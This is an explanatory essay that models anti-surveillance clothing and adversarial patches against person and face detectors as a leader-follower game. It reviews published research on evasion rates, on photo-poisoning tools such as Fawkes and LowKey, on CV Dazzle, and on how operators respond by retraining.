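# Anti-surveillance clothing as a game in which the wearer moves first and the camera operator responds

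## Who moves first, who moves second and what each side wants

Anti-surveillance clothing is meant to interfere with automated camera systems. One kind carries an adversarial pattern, a printed design computed to make image-recognition software err. The wearer, or evader, hopes to walk past a camera without the software detecting anyone. The operator is whoever runs the surveillance system, together with the vendor who trains its software. (Many papers call the evader the attacker and the operator the defender.) The evader moves first, because the design has to be settled before the cloth is printed, and the operator can then study the garment and change the software. Game theorists have a model for this kind of contest, and most of the vocabulary below comes from it.

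### What the software does

A person detector marks where people appear in an image. It outputs rectangles, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person, and the system discards those that score below a cut-off. Identifying people is a separate task, done by face recognition, which compares a face with stored faces and returns a match. In many systems detection comes first, and the software that counts people or follows them from camera to camera works only on the detector's rectangles.

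A printed pattern works by lowering the detector's "person" score. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a computer to search for a print that lowered the highest such score in the frame, allowing for the way cloth wrinkles as its wearer moves. When even the highest score drops below the cut-off, the software marks nobody, although a human watching the footage sees a person in a conspicuous T-shirt. The evasion rate is the share of video frames in which this happens. Their printed shirt achieved 57% against YOLOv2, a detector since replaced by newer versions.

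What an evader can wear without being stopped depends on the kind of software in use. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a group of people on a watch list who want to get any one of their members into a guarded area. Cameras look for their faces, and guards make sure that everyone's face stays visible. They need a disguise that still passes for a real, mostly uncovered face. Someone in a patterned shirt doesn't alter their face and needs only to avoid a guard finding the shirt odd enough to act on. Where no human is watching, they don't need to worry about that either. However, the shirt does nothing against face recognition software.

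### The order of events

From the first sketch to the operator's full reply there are seven steps.

| Step | Who acts | What that party knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design | Evader | Published detectors, and perhaps the one in the cameras |
| 2. Print | Evader | The same, but the pattern can no longer change |
| 3. Wear | Evader | Seldom whether a given camera missed |
| 4. Record | Operator | Nothing yet, though the footage now contains the pattern |
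| 5. Notice | Operator | That people in a certain garment go unmarked |
| 6. Retrain | Operator | The design as it looks on camera |
| 7. Update the cameras | Operator | How the new detector does against the garment |

Retraining means training the detector further on new labelled images, here images of the garment. The response lag is the time from the garment's first appearance in step 3 to the day in step 7 when the cameras in use can detect its wearer. The designer and the wearer are often different people, but treating them as one player does little harm because the wearer can't change what the designer chose.

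In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move first. The other, the follower, sees that move and chooses the most profitable reply, called the best response. The textbook example is a firm that fixes its output before a rival does. According to Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016), the leader must have no way to back out, and the follower must see the commitment before moving. Announcing a move is not enough, because a leader who can still back out may profit from doing so, and the follower will expect it.

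Printed cloth meets the requirement that the first mover can't backtrack about as well as anything could. It is less certain that the operator sees the commitment, because a missed detection sets off no alarm and the footage may sit in storage for months before anybody looks at it, if anybody does.

Before step 1, the cameras already run some detector, and the designer may have studied it or one like it. So the evader responds to the old detector, then commits to a design before the operator chooses the next one.

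### What each side gains and pays

Write $x$ for the design, $d$ for the detector that the cameras run and $e(x,d)$ for the evasion rate, a number between 0 and 1. The evader's payoff $U_E$ and the operator's payoff $U_O$ are then

$$U_E(x,d) = v\,e(x,d) - c(x)$$

$$U_O(x,d) = -\ell\,e(x,d) - k(d)$$

Here $v$ is the value to the wearer of going undetected in every frame, and $c(x)$ is the burden of printing and wearing the design, including money, stares and discomfort. The operator's loss from missing the wearer in every frame is $\ell$, and $k(d)$ is the cost of putting detector $d$ into the cameras, which is zero for the detector already there.

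For any other detector, $k(d)$ covers computing, testing, distribution and the staff time to collect and label footage. It can also include lost accuracy. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, retrained Android malware detectors on disguised malware and warn that too many rounds of retraining may overfit the detectors to that one disguise and make them worse on ordinary files. The equivalent for cameras would be a detector that detects people wearing the shirt but does worse on everyone else.

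The general form comes from work on email spam. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) gave each side its own cost function. The spammer's cost rises when the filter catches a message, and it also rises with the size of any alteration to the messages. The filter's cost depends on its errors and the complexity of its model, but not on replacing one model with another, so the term $k(d)$ is an important addition to their set-up.

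The sizes of $v$ and $\ell$ also depend on who the parties are. For a dissident in a repressive state, one detection outside a banned meeting may lead to arrest, so $v$ is enormous, and the state may assign a high $\ell$ to missing that person. An ordinary police force looking for a robbery suspect may have a high $\ell$ for the suspect and almost none for other people who own the shirt. A shop that counts its visitors loses only one count when it misses someone. The order of moves is the same in all these cases, but the stakes differ so much that a result about one operator may not apply to another, and no result from the model shows which side ought to win.

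### A game with two designs and two detectors

A small example shows how much can hang on the order. All its numbers are invented for illustration. The evader can print design A or design B, and the operator can run detector a or detector b, but not both at once. For the moment all costs are zero, so the evader wants the evasion rate as high as possible and the operator wants it as low as possible. The evasion rates are:

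| | Detector a | Detector b |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 10% | 90% |
| Design B | 90% | 10% |

If the operator knows which design the evader has printed, the operator runs detector a against design A and detector b against design B, so the evader gets 10% either way. With the same designs and software but the order reversed, the operator has to fix the detector first, and the evader then prints the design that this detector handles badly and gets 90%.

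Now suppose the evader chooses at random, printing A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, and the operator knows $p$ but not which one was printed. The expected evasion rate is $0.1p + 0.9(1-p) = 0.9 - 0.8p$ against detector a and $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$ against detector b. The operator chooses the detector with the lower evasion rate. The evader therefore does best with a fair coin toss, $p = 1/2$, which makes the rate 50% against either detector.

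This is a mixed commitment, in which the wearer commits to a probability distribution over designs and the operator knows the distribution but not the draw. The wearer gains from randomising only if the draw stays secret. Conitzer points out that committing to a distribution differs from randomising over which single move to commit to, because in the second case a follower who sees the outcome can respond to it. Someone who tosses a coin at home, prints B and then walks past the same camera for a month has committed to B, and the evasion rate falls to 10% once the operator has responded. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), a paper on targeted phishing emails, notes that in practice a follower more commonly observes the leader's actual move than the distribution behind it.

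A crowd comes closer to a real mixed commitment than one person can. If half the wearers in a city have A and half have B, either detector misses them in 50% of frames on average, even when the operator knows both designs. But this result depends on the table having only two detectors. If a third detector missed each design in only 10% of frames, mixing designs by coin toss or across a crowd would gain nothing over an open commitment. Whether such a detector exists would have to be tested.

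The gap between leading and following is general. For any table of evasion rates,

$$\max_x \min_d e(x,d) \;\le\; \min_d \max_x e(x,d).$$

On the left side of the inequality, the evader leads. The operator responds to each design with the detector that gives the lowest rate, so the evader picks the design whose lowest rate is highest. On the right side, the operator leads and the evader responds. The inequality holds because, for any design $x$ and any detector $d$, the lowest rate in the row of $x$ is at most $e(x,d)$, which is at most the highest rate in the column of $d$. Every row minimum, including the largest, is therefore at most every column maximum, including the smallest.

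The example is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) states that following is never worse than leading in such games. Moving first and moving second give a player the same result only if the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves that neither side would want to change alone. The table above has none, because in every cell one of the players would do better by changing moves.

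Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prove the corresponding ranking for a neural-network classifier and an adversary who tries to fool it. The classifier's loss is highest when the classifier leads, lowest when the adversary leads, and in between when both move at once and may randomise. They also give a matrix game with a free parameter $a$ between 0 and 1, in which the adversary gets $-a$ by leading, $0$ by following and $-a/(1+a)$ in the randomised game. With $a = 1/2$ these are $-1/2$, $0$ and $-1/3$, so randomising recovers a third of what the adversary loses by going first. The shirt example gives 50%, exactly halfway between 10% and 90%, because that example is symmetric.

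Randomising always removes the penalty for going first in a zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides of the inequality become equal once both players can use mixed strategies. Game theorists call this common number the value of the game. In the example the value is 50%. The evader can secure it by choosing between the designs with equal probability, and an operator who had to go first could hold the evader to it by secretly choosing between the detectors with equal probability. The evader loses nothing by going first because both detectors do equally well at $p = 1/2$, so the operator can't exploit knowing $p$.

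Knowing $p$ only roughly doesn't help the operator either. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies followers who have seen a finite number of draws and must estimate the distribution from them. In a zero-sum game, the leader does at least as well against such a follower as against one who knows the distribution exactly. This guarantee does not extend to games in general, since the paper also gives an example in which the same uncertainty eliminates the leader's advantage.

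### Why response costs matter

The real contest is not zero-sum because each side has costs that are not gains for the other. Money the operator spends on retraining, for example, does not go to the evader. A difference between $v$ and $\ell$ alone would not make the contest non-zero-sum, since the payoffs could be rescaled so that one side's gain equaled the other's loss.

In one version of the table's game, the cameras run detector b and the evader has printed A. The operator would lose 100 if the cameras missed the wearer in every frame, and would lose 90 by switching to detector a (these numbers are also invented). Staying with b means losing 90 from missed detections. Switching means losing 100, with 10 from missed detections and 90 from the switch. The operator therefore stays with b, and the evader keeps the 90% evasion rate. Both prefer this to a switch, so the game is not zero-sum,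 because players in a zero-sum game never both prefer one outcome to another. The open commitment that was worth 10% to the evader when the operator could respond for free is now worth 90%. Much therefore depends on the response threshold, the loss above which the operator does better by responding.

Once a game is not zero-sum, leading can even be an advantage. Conitzer uses this example, in which player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and player 1's payoff stands first in each cell:

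| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, player 1 picks U, which is better whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can work this out and picks L, so each gets 1. If player 1 commits to D beforehand, player 2 does better with R, and player 1 gets 2. If player 1 instead commits to playing U and D with equal probability, player 2 is indifferent between L and R, and player 1 gets 2.5 on average if player 2 picks R.

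That last gain is fragile. If the probability of U rises to 51%, player 2 switches to L, which cuts player 1's payoff from 2.5 to 0.51. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that such fragility is normal. When the payoffs of a two-by-two game are drawn from a continuous distribution, the leader's best commitment is, with probability one, either a single move or an unstable mixture. The coin toss between shirts is not fragile in this way because it belongs to a zero-sum game, and at 51% on design A the evader still gets 49.2%. In the real game, where costs matter, the analogue of player 1's mixture would be a design, or a number of wearers, that keeps the operator's losses just below the level that would justify a response. An evader who misjudges that level slightly may lose most of the benefit.

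### Two orders of play in the literature

In much of the research on adversarial machine learning, the classifier moves first. Brückner and Scheffer model a spam game in which the spammer learns the filter's parameters and then rewrites the messages. They mention earlier work with the order reversed but set it aside because a learner who already knows how the data will change "only has to solve a simple optimization problem". This is a fair objection for spam, since a spammer can issue a new template whenever the filter changes. But a shirt cannot change after printing, so a camera operator who has good footage of it faces a problem close to the easy one they set aside.

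In *A Game Theoretical vulnerability analysis of Adversarial Attack*, Hossain, Tavakkoli and Sengupta (2022) describe a game in which the attacker moves first. They trained a network to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to tell people from programs, using a set of 20,000 generated images. The attacker chooses one of two ways to alter the images, one of which cut the network's accuracy to 33%. The network then retrains on the altered images and repeats this while its accuracy is below 85%. The paper calls the game "simultaneous" in some places and Stackelberg in others, although these are different games.

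Confusion about who moves first is not rare. Gao and colleagues show that adversarial training, the standard defence in which a network learns from deliberately misleading images, corresponds to the game in which the classifier leads. *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) describes the same kind of training with the adversary as leader and the defender as a follower who updates the model. The two accounts probably describe different stages. During training, the model is updated in response to misleading images, whereas after training the adversary responds to the finished network. Both descriptions can be right, but a reader has to know which one a paper uses to understand what its results show.

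In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state who moves first and whether the game repeats. They argue that an attack that does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. A defender who moves second then has a significant advantage, because they can collect samples from that distribution and train on them. If the attack does depend on the defender's model, there is no fixed distribution to learn, and the defence has to hold against attacks that nobody has made yet. Several published methods for detecting manipulated images seemed sound against fixed attacks but failed when other researchers designed attacks to defeat them. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules might have prevented this cycle. They borrow the terms "reactive" for a defence that adapts to current attacks and "proactive" for one that must anticipate future attacks.

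A printed garment falls partly on each side of that distinction. Its designer may well have computed the pattern against a particular detector, so the method depends on the defender's model, but every copy keeps the same print whatever the operator installs later. An operator who installs a detector before the shirt exists needs a proactive defence. Once the shirt has been on camera and someone has noticed it, a reactive defence may be enough.

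## The view that a fixed design must lose

A camera operator needs time to respond to a new garment, but on the most pessimistic view of anti-surveillance clothing, the operator always has enough. Sooner or later some detector will work despite the garment, and the wearer can then only buy a different garment.

The best-developed argument for this view is about photographs. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) examined tools that people use to alter their pictures before posting them online. Once a company has copied an altered picture, the user can't change that copy, but the company can keep changing its software. They concluded that no tool of this kind can protect its users.

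### Photos that nobody can take back

Some companies copy huge numbers of photos from the web to train face-recognition models. Fawkes, released in July 2020, and LowKey, released in January 2021, are tools for spoiling that training. Each slightly alters the pixels in a user's photos, so that a model trained on them associates the user with features their real face doesn't have. If someone later submits an ordinary photo of the user, perhaps from a security camera, the model should name the wrong person. Researchers call this poisoning, because it corrupts the training data. A patterned shirt is instead a form of evasion, which corrupts the image the software analyzes.

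Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest as a game between a user and a trainer, the company that builds the model. In the static version, the user alters a set of photos, the trainer trains one model on them, and the game ends with a test on unaltered photos. The user wins if the model gets the user's name wrong and the altered photos still look close to the originals. This version doesn't account for the trainer trying again later.

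In each round of the dynamic version, the user posts new photos altered with whatever tool is current, and the trainer may use any method to train on everything collected so far. Suppose that in round 5 the trainer finds a method that copes with the alterations of rounds 1 to 3. The trainer can then use the photos from those rounds and ignore everything newer. This works because faces change slowly, so a model trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still recognise them at 30. A better tool in round 6 doesn't help the user, because the trainer doesn't need the round 6 photos.

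"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" argues that no arms race is possible between users who alter their photos and those who train facial recognition models. In an arms race, either side can recover lost ground by inventing something better, but here only the trainer can. The user's alteration has to defeat every model that anyone trains for as long as the face stays recognisable, while the trainer needs just one model that works.

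They also argue that even a perfect tool would have come too late for most people, who already have unaltered photos online. A trainer could use only pictures older than the first of these tools. In their tests, a single unaltered photo among a user's altered ones was enough to break the protection.

### An operator who trains on the attack

The trainer can respond in two ways. An adaptive trainer obtains the tool and trains against it, while an oblivious trainer knows nothing about it and just moves to better models as they appear.

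The adaptive response is easy when the tool is public, as Fawkes and LowKey are. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this response on FaceScrub, which has over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They chose one celebrity as the user, altered 70% of that person's photos for the training set, and tested the system on the other 30%, unaltered. They left everybody else's photos alone. They repeated this for 20 celebrities in total and averaged the results. The recognition system used a feature extractor, a network that turns a photo into a list of numbers, and gave each test photo the name of the training photo with the closest list.

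With an ordinary extractor called WebFace, the system misnamed protected users in 55% to 77% of test photos, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected users. The researchers then ran the tools on photos of 265 other celebrities and trained WebFace to give the altered and unaltered versions the same name. After that, the error rate for protected users was no higher than for anyone else. They point out that this training is much easier than general adversarial training because the alterations stay fixed.

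They also trained a network to detect altered photos, using pictures of 25 people, and tested it on pictures of 20 others. For LowKey and for Fawkes at its strongest setting, 99.8% of the photos it flagged had been altered, and it caught 99.8% of the altered ones. A detector trained only on Fawkes photos did nearly as well on LowKey's, with 99.4% accuracy, but one trained only on LowKey photos caught just 43.9% of those altered by Fawkes. A trainer can use such a detector to discard altered photos, and the police could use it to pick out people who seem to have something to hide. A loud shirt could attract the same suspicion even without a detector.

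A tool that altered each person's photos in a different, secret way might defeat this kind of training, but designing one was an open problem in 2021, and it would not help against a trainer who waits.

Lost accuracy is part of the cost $k(d)$ and might deter the operator from responding. The researchers avoided this loss by running two models. An accurate one looked at each photo first, and a more robust one took over only when the first had low confidence in its match. They arranged for this to happen with fewer than 2% of unaltered photos. The pair was at least as accurate as the best single model and still resisted the tools. This method doesn't transfer directly to person detectors. A face recogniser can output a low confidence score when it finds no good match, but a detector that misses a person outputs nothing, just as it does for an empty pavement. The operator would probably have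 to run the second detector on every frame, or at least on every rectangle that scored just below the cut-off.

### An operator who waits

The oblivious response needs no knowledge of the tool, so if it works reliably, keeping the tool secret can't protect the user. The original version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only for WebFace, the model its designers had computed it against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, raised the error rate to 100% for the newer model it targeted and also worked against three others. It failed against MagFace, a recogniser published in March 2021. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text, that the researchers had adapted to faces.

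Users couldn't restore their protection by switching tools. When half of someone's photos had been altered with the original Fawkes and the other half with version 1.0, the error rate of the model that version 1.0 targeted fell from 100% to 6%.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues read these results as evidence that protection wears off as models improve. The release dates only partly support this reading. Fawkes's original version failed against several models that were older than Fawkes, and version 1.0 failed against a model released a month before it. LowKey worked against MagFace, which was newer, but failed against CLIP, which OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey. The tools failed against models unlike those their designers had worked with, and later models are often, but not always, unlike earlier ones.

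In its original form, CLIP correctly named 83% of unaltered photos and had a 29% error rate on photos altered with LowKey. Training it further on faces raised its accuracy on unaltered photos above 95% but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. The researchers recovered much of that resistance by averaging the weights of the two versions, which gave 92% accuracy on unaltered photos and a 16% error rate under LowKey. That error rate is about twice the rate on unaltered photos but far below WebFace's under LowKey.

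To study the effect of time more directly, they turned from faces to ImageNet, a standard test in which software names the object in a picture. They computed alterations to fool four of the best classifiers of 2015 at once, changing no pixel by more than 16 of its 255 levels. The alterations cut the share of pictures with the right label among the four models' top five guesses from 93% to 0%. They then showed the same altered pictures to networks published later. The figures below, selected from their results, give the share of pictures for which the first guess was right.

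| Network | Published | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| SWSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 44% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The trend is clear enough but uneven, and none of these networks was trained against the attack. The two networks from May 2019 have the same architecture, but their makers trained them differently. One did much better than the other, and neither matched the best network of 2018. The attack was still harmful after five years, since ViT-16 lost nearly a third of its correct answers.

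### CV Dazzle

The best-known case outside the laboratory predates these experiments. Adam Harvey began the project in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University, according to *CV Dazzle*, his account of it. He used make-up and hairstyles to defeat the Viola-Jones algorithm, then the usual software for finding faces in images. It looked for the light and dark patterns typical of a face, such as dark areas around the eyes and symmetry between the two halves, and Harvey's designs reversed or broke up those patterns. He tested five looks on still photos against four versions of the detector and reports that they blocked it in 19 of the 20 combinations.

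Those looks no longer work, as Harvey acknowledges. Security systems replaced Viola-Jones with neural networks at some point between 2013 and 2016, and since 2016 his site has advised people not to use looks 1 to 5. The first look therefore had a response lag of three to six years. The fifth, which *The New York Times* commissioned in December 2013, may have been out of date almost immediately. Nothing in his account suggests that the industry changed its software because of CV Dazzle. The change was an oblivious response that defeated all five looks together.

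The designs all stopped working at once because everyone had been using the same algorithm. Harvey makes this point about HyperFace, his later textile pattern, which made the same kind of detector report faces where there were none. He says that defeating one detection profile used to mean defeating it everywhere, but that this is no longer true with neural networks. The earlier uniformity had helped the wearer, but it also meant that one industry-wide change of method ended the protection nearly everywhere.

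Harvey doesn't accept that CV Dazzle as such has failed. He calls it a technique, not a specific pattern, and in 2020 he made two new looks intended to work against neural networks. This distinction has more practical value for someone who wears make-up, and can change it the next morning, than for the owner of a printed shirt. But HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021) quotes him as calling neural networks "anti-fragile", meaning that attacks make them stronger, and in July 2026 Bluewin's *Are AI cameras overwhelmed by outfits like these?* reported that he considers technical camouflage inherently a stopgap.

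### Whether old patterns fool newer models

Recent work on photos mostly finds that whoever commits first is in a weak position. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), which surveys alterations that protect pictures from misuse, describes a "first-mover disadvantage" for alterations aimed at image-generating software. It distinguishes routine pressure, such as compression by websites, from adaptive pressure, where someone deliberately removes the protection.

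Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) retested Fawkes and LowKey in *AuraMask*, using three face recognisers to match altered photos with their own originals. ArcFace still matched 97% of LowKey's photos and 86% of those from Fawkes's strongest setting, while FaceNet matched about half of each. These results are weak evidence that the tools' protection has weakened over time, because the recognisers are older than the tools, and matching a photo with its own original is the hardest case for any protection.

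*Protego* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer tool that can do far better. The success rate of a search for a person's photos fell from 71.68% to at most 1.05% when either the query or the stored photos carried the tool's alteration, and to 18.09% when both did. The tool's designers computed the alteration without using the searching model, but they did use nine others, some of which shared its architecture or training data. The test therefore shows protection against an unseen model similar to known ones, but it can't show whether that protection would hold against a new type of model.

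For person detectors, the recent experiments mostly use new patterns too. Researchers compute a patch, a printed pattern to wear or carry, against one detector and then test it on others. Many of these detectors belong to the YOLO family, including YOLOv2, which Xu and colleagues' T-shirt fooled. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that a patch computed against YOLOv5 had an evasion rate of 87.05% against YOLOv2. Patches computed against YOLO detectors had much lower rates, 3.81% to 29.90%, against Faster R-CNN, which works in two stages. Patches computed against D-DETR, a detector built on a transformer network, had evasion rates of about 74% against YOLO detectors, while patches computed against YOLO detectors had rates of 16.19% to 61.90% against D-DETR.

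Other results are better for the wearer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which uses a different method, reports successful transfer in both directions between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), which deals with self-driving cars, is more relevant to whether old patches work on newer detectors. Its patches were made using older detectors and still worked against the newer YOLOv8, YOLO11 and RT-DETR2. Sometimes the detector still marked the person, but with two separate rectangles, one on the head and another over the patch and legs. That would make a visitor count wrong, but it might still set off an intruder alarm.

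In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches computed against Faster R-CNN in a physical setting lowered the average confidence of several other detectors, including YOLOv11, by 52.4%. This figure is not an evasion rate, because lower confidence helps a wearer only if it falls below the detector's cut-off.

Patches not designed for person detectors are much less effective. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested some on object detectors and measured mean average precision, a standard accuracy score that covers all types of object. YOLOv8 fell from 36.69 to 33.41 and YOLOv11 from 45.66 to 41.51. Each lost about 9% of its score, so the newer detector was no more resistant than the older one. Adding image noise lowered the scores to 15.87 and 25.54, but noise harms a detector by itself, so the patch can account for only part of that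 drop.

These tests suggest that similarity between detectors matters more than age. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), which tested patches on 21 ordinary detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, also suggests this. In some of its training schedules, patches computed against detectors hardened over more rounds worked less well against the ordinary ones, possibly because the hardened detectors were less similar to them. An operator who moves from one YOLO version to the next may therefore gain little against an old shirt, while one who changes to a different architecture may gain a lot.

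The most direct test of the pessimistic view would be to print a pattern published in 2020 and show it to 2026 detectors, and no one seems to have done this. The claim that old prints lose their effect is plausible, and CV Dazzle is an example from face detection, but nobody appears to have measured how fast this happens to clothing.

### From photos to clothes

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues do not claim that their argument covers clothing. In a short note they say that evasion favours the attacker, because the defender must commit to a defence and the attacker can then adapt to it. Someone who changes their appearance at the moment of recognition can adapt to software that is already installed, so on this account they move second, the reverse of the order in the photo game.

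A printed garment is guaranteed to keep that advantage only until the operator changes the detector. The note is about an attacker who can keep revising, but a clothing designer can revise only the next product, not the garments people already own.

The argument against an arms race also assumes that old data stay useful, which is true of photos used for training but not of live detection. A trainer can ignore all new photos because the old ones already show what a particular face looks like. A live camera operator wants to know who is at the gate now, and last year's footage can't show that. If the evader arrives in a new design, the operator has to deal with that design. It therefore seems hard to avoid the conclusion, which is an inference from the paper's model and not a claim in it, that each garment may be bound to fail against live detection without the whole series being bound to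 fail. How well the series does depends on how quickly each side can update and on who pays for the new garments.

### Live alerts and stored footage

Stored footage is different because a recording of someone in a patterned shirt is as fixed as a photo on the web. The operator can search it again with a detector that didn't exist when the wearer walked past. The argument about photos therefore applies directly, including its point about arms races, since a better shirt next year can't hide the wearer in last year's recording.

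Write $d_0$ for the detector running when the wearer passes the camera and $d_t$ for the one in use $t$ days later. A live alert depends only on $e(x,d_0)$. If the operator keeps the footage for $T$ days and searches it with every detector that arrives in the meantime, the evasion rate on that footage is at most

$$\min_{0 \le t \le T} e(x,d_t).$$

This number can fall as $T$ grows, but it can't rise, because the operator can go back to the earlier detector after a bad update.

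The wearer's value $v$ then splits into a part $v_L$ for avoiding live alerts and a part $v_S$ for staying undetected in later searches:

$$U_E = v_L\,e(x,d_0) + v_S \min_{0 \le t \le T} e(x,d_t) - c(x).$$

In an invented example, the shirt has an evasion rate of 60% on the day, a later detector cuts that to 10%, the total value $v$ is 100 and the shirt costs 20 to buy and wear. Someone who cares only about getting past the gate gains $60 - 20 = 40$. Someone who cares only about what the police can find next month gets $10 - 20 = -10$, and so loses 10 by wearing the shirt. The dissident outside a banned meeting may well be in this second group. As with a single unaltered photo online, one good frame may be enough to identify them, and the shirt does nothing to hide their face once a detector has found them.

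In a public demonstration in August 2026, cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen covered a Toyota Yaris in a computed pattern and drove it past a camera made by the surveillance company Flock at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas. According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car correctly, but its detection software logged nothing. Assodigitale cautions that the camera's alert logs have not been made public. Even if the demonstration went as Swearingen describes, he prevented an alert but left an intact recording in which later software could still detect the car.

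The law can determine whether live recognition or later searching matters to the wearer. Bluewin reports that Germany changed its Federal Police Act in July 2026 to allow real-time face recognition at railway stations in situations of particular risk. Switzerland has no legal basis for real-time face recognition in public spaces, but several cantonal police forces use software to compare wanted photos with databases after the event. These rules concern faces, which a patterned shirt leaves uncovered, but the distinction between live and later searches also applies to searches for people in general. A garment that works for only one season offers little protection where the police may search only after the event.

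Delay can still be useful. Lagogiannis and colleagues describe the purpose of obfuscation as evading, obstructing or buying time, not necessarily as permanent protection. A wearer who needs to avoid detection for an hour may not mind if a search succeeds a year later. The photo argument also applies to footage only for as long as the operator keeps it. If a shop deletes its recordings after, say, 30 days, only a detector that becomes available within that time can find the wearer in them, whereas a copied photo can stay in a company's collection for as long as the face remains recognisable.

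## The view that whoever updates more slowly is the first mover

A camera operator who installs a detector and leaves it unchanged for two years has also made a commitment. During that time, a garment designer can study that detector, or a published one like it, and print whatever pattern works against it. If the software changes less often than people buy clothes, the operator has moved first. In the invented table with two designs and two detectors, having the operator move first instead of the wearer raised the evasion rate from 10% to 90%.

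### What happens to a defence that stays put

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues based their remark that evasion favours the attacker on an earlier study of image classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published methods for protecting neural networks against misleading inputs, chosen to cover a range of ideas. All had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. Each method's developers claimed it could withstand an attacker who knows everything about the model, including its internal weights.

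For each defence, the researchers read the paper and the source code, guessed which part was weakest and built an attack for that defence alone. They got past all thirteen. Accuracy fell well below what the designers had claimed, though not always to zero, and in most cases the defended model did no better than an ordinary one. The designers of twelve defences confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

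The designers had not been careless. By 2020 nearly everyone tested a new defence against an adaptive attack, meaning one made with that defence in mind, whereas almost nobody had in 2017. One team, which used extra networks to reject manipulated images, "seemed to have done everything right". Its method's accuracy under attack still fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, with both set to reject 5% of ordinary images by mistake. The accuracy of ME-Net, which hides random parts of an image and reconstructs them, fell from 35% to 15%.

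The attackers' advantage came mostly from timing. Designers chose the attacks for their own tests, and often reused one that had beaten an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues could wait until a defence was final and then look for what its designers had missed. They needed no new techniques, but they had to study each of the thirteen defences because no single attack worked on all of them.

The study also offers an informal rule that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust in general. The rule was meant as a warning against testing new defences on old attacks, but it also helps the camera operator, who can stop a particular printed shirt without a generally robust detector. The study therefore supports the pessimist about clothing when the operator moves after the shirt appears, and the optimist when the designer moves after the detector is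 installed.

Clothing designers have a harder job than these researchers had. The study concerned classifiers rather than person detectors, and the researchers had full access to each model and could compute a separate alteration for each input. A shirt's single print has to work from every angle and however the cloth folds, and its designer may know only that the vendor's detector resembles published ones. An installed person detector is therefore probably less vulnerable to new shirts than the thirteen defences were to the researchers' attacks.

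Still, an operator can't yet install a defence that will keep working for years. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers have been proposing and breaking defences for more than ten years. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it becomes expensive for large models, doesn't generalise to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Breaking a defence has mostly taken expert labour, though *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI agent could already break 75% of textbook-style defences and 13% of real ones.

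### Speed decides the order of play

A shirt designer who studies an installed detector is clearly the follower in that round. Who leads is less obvious when both sides revise over many rounds. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Tijana Zrnic, Eric Mazumdar, Shankar Sastry and Michael Jordan argue that the leader is determined by which side updates more often.

They study strategic classification, in which people change the data an algorithm sees to get a better result. For example, a loan applicant might open several credit cards to raise their credit score. The decision-maker chooses a model $\theta$, and the agents collectively choose $\mu$, which summarises how they alter their data. The decision-maker's loss is $L(\mu,\theta)$ and the agents' loss is $R(\mu,\theta)$. Neither side knows the other's loss function, so neither can calculate the best move in advance,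 and both must learn from repeated play.

The agents reconsider their behaviour at fixed intervals, while the decision-maker can choose how often to update. Time runs in epochs, each with one update by the slower side followed by a fixed number $\tau$ of updates by the faster side.

Their running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers do best to write whatever gets past it now, so for a given $\theta$ they minimise $R(\mu,\theta)$. Suppose instead that the filter retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their messages once a week. The filter in place when they write the new messages hardly matters to them, because most of the week's clicks depend on the filter that comes afterwards. If $\theta_{BR}(\mu)$ is the decision-maker's best response to $\mu$, the spammers should now minimise

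$$R(\mu,\theta_{BR}(\mu)).$$

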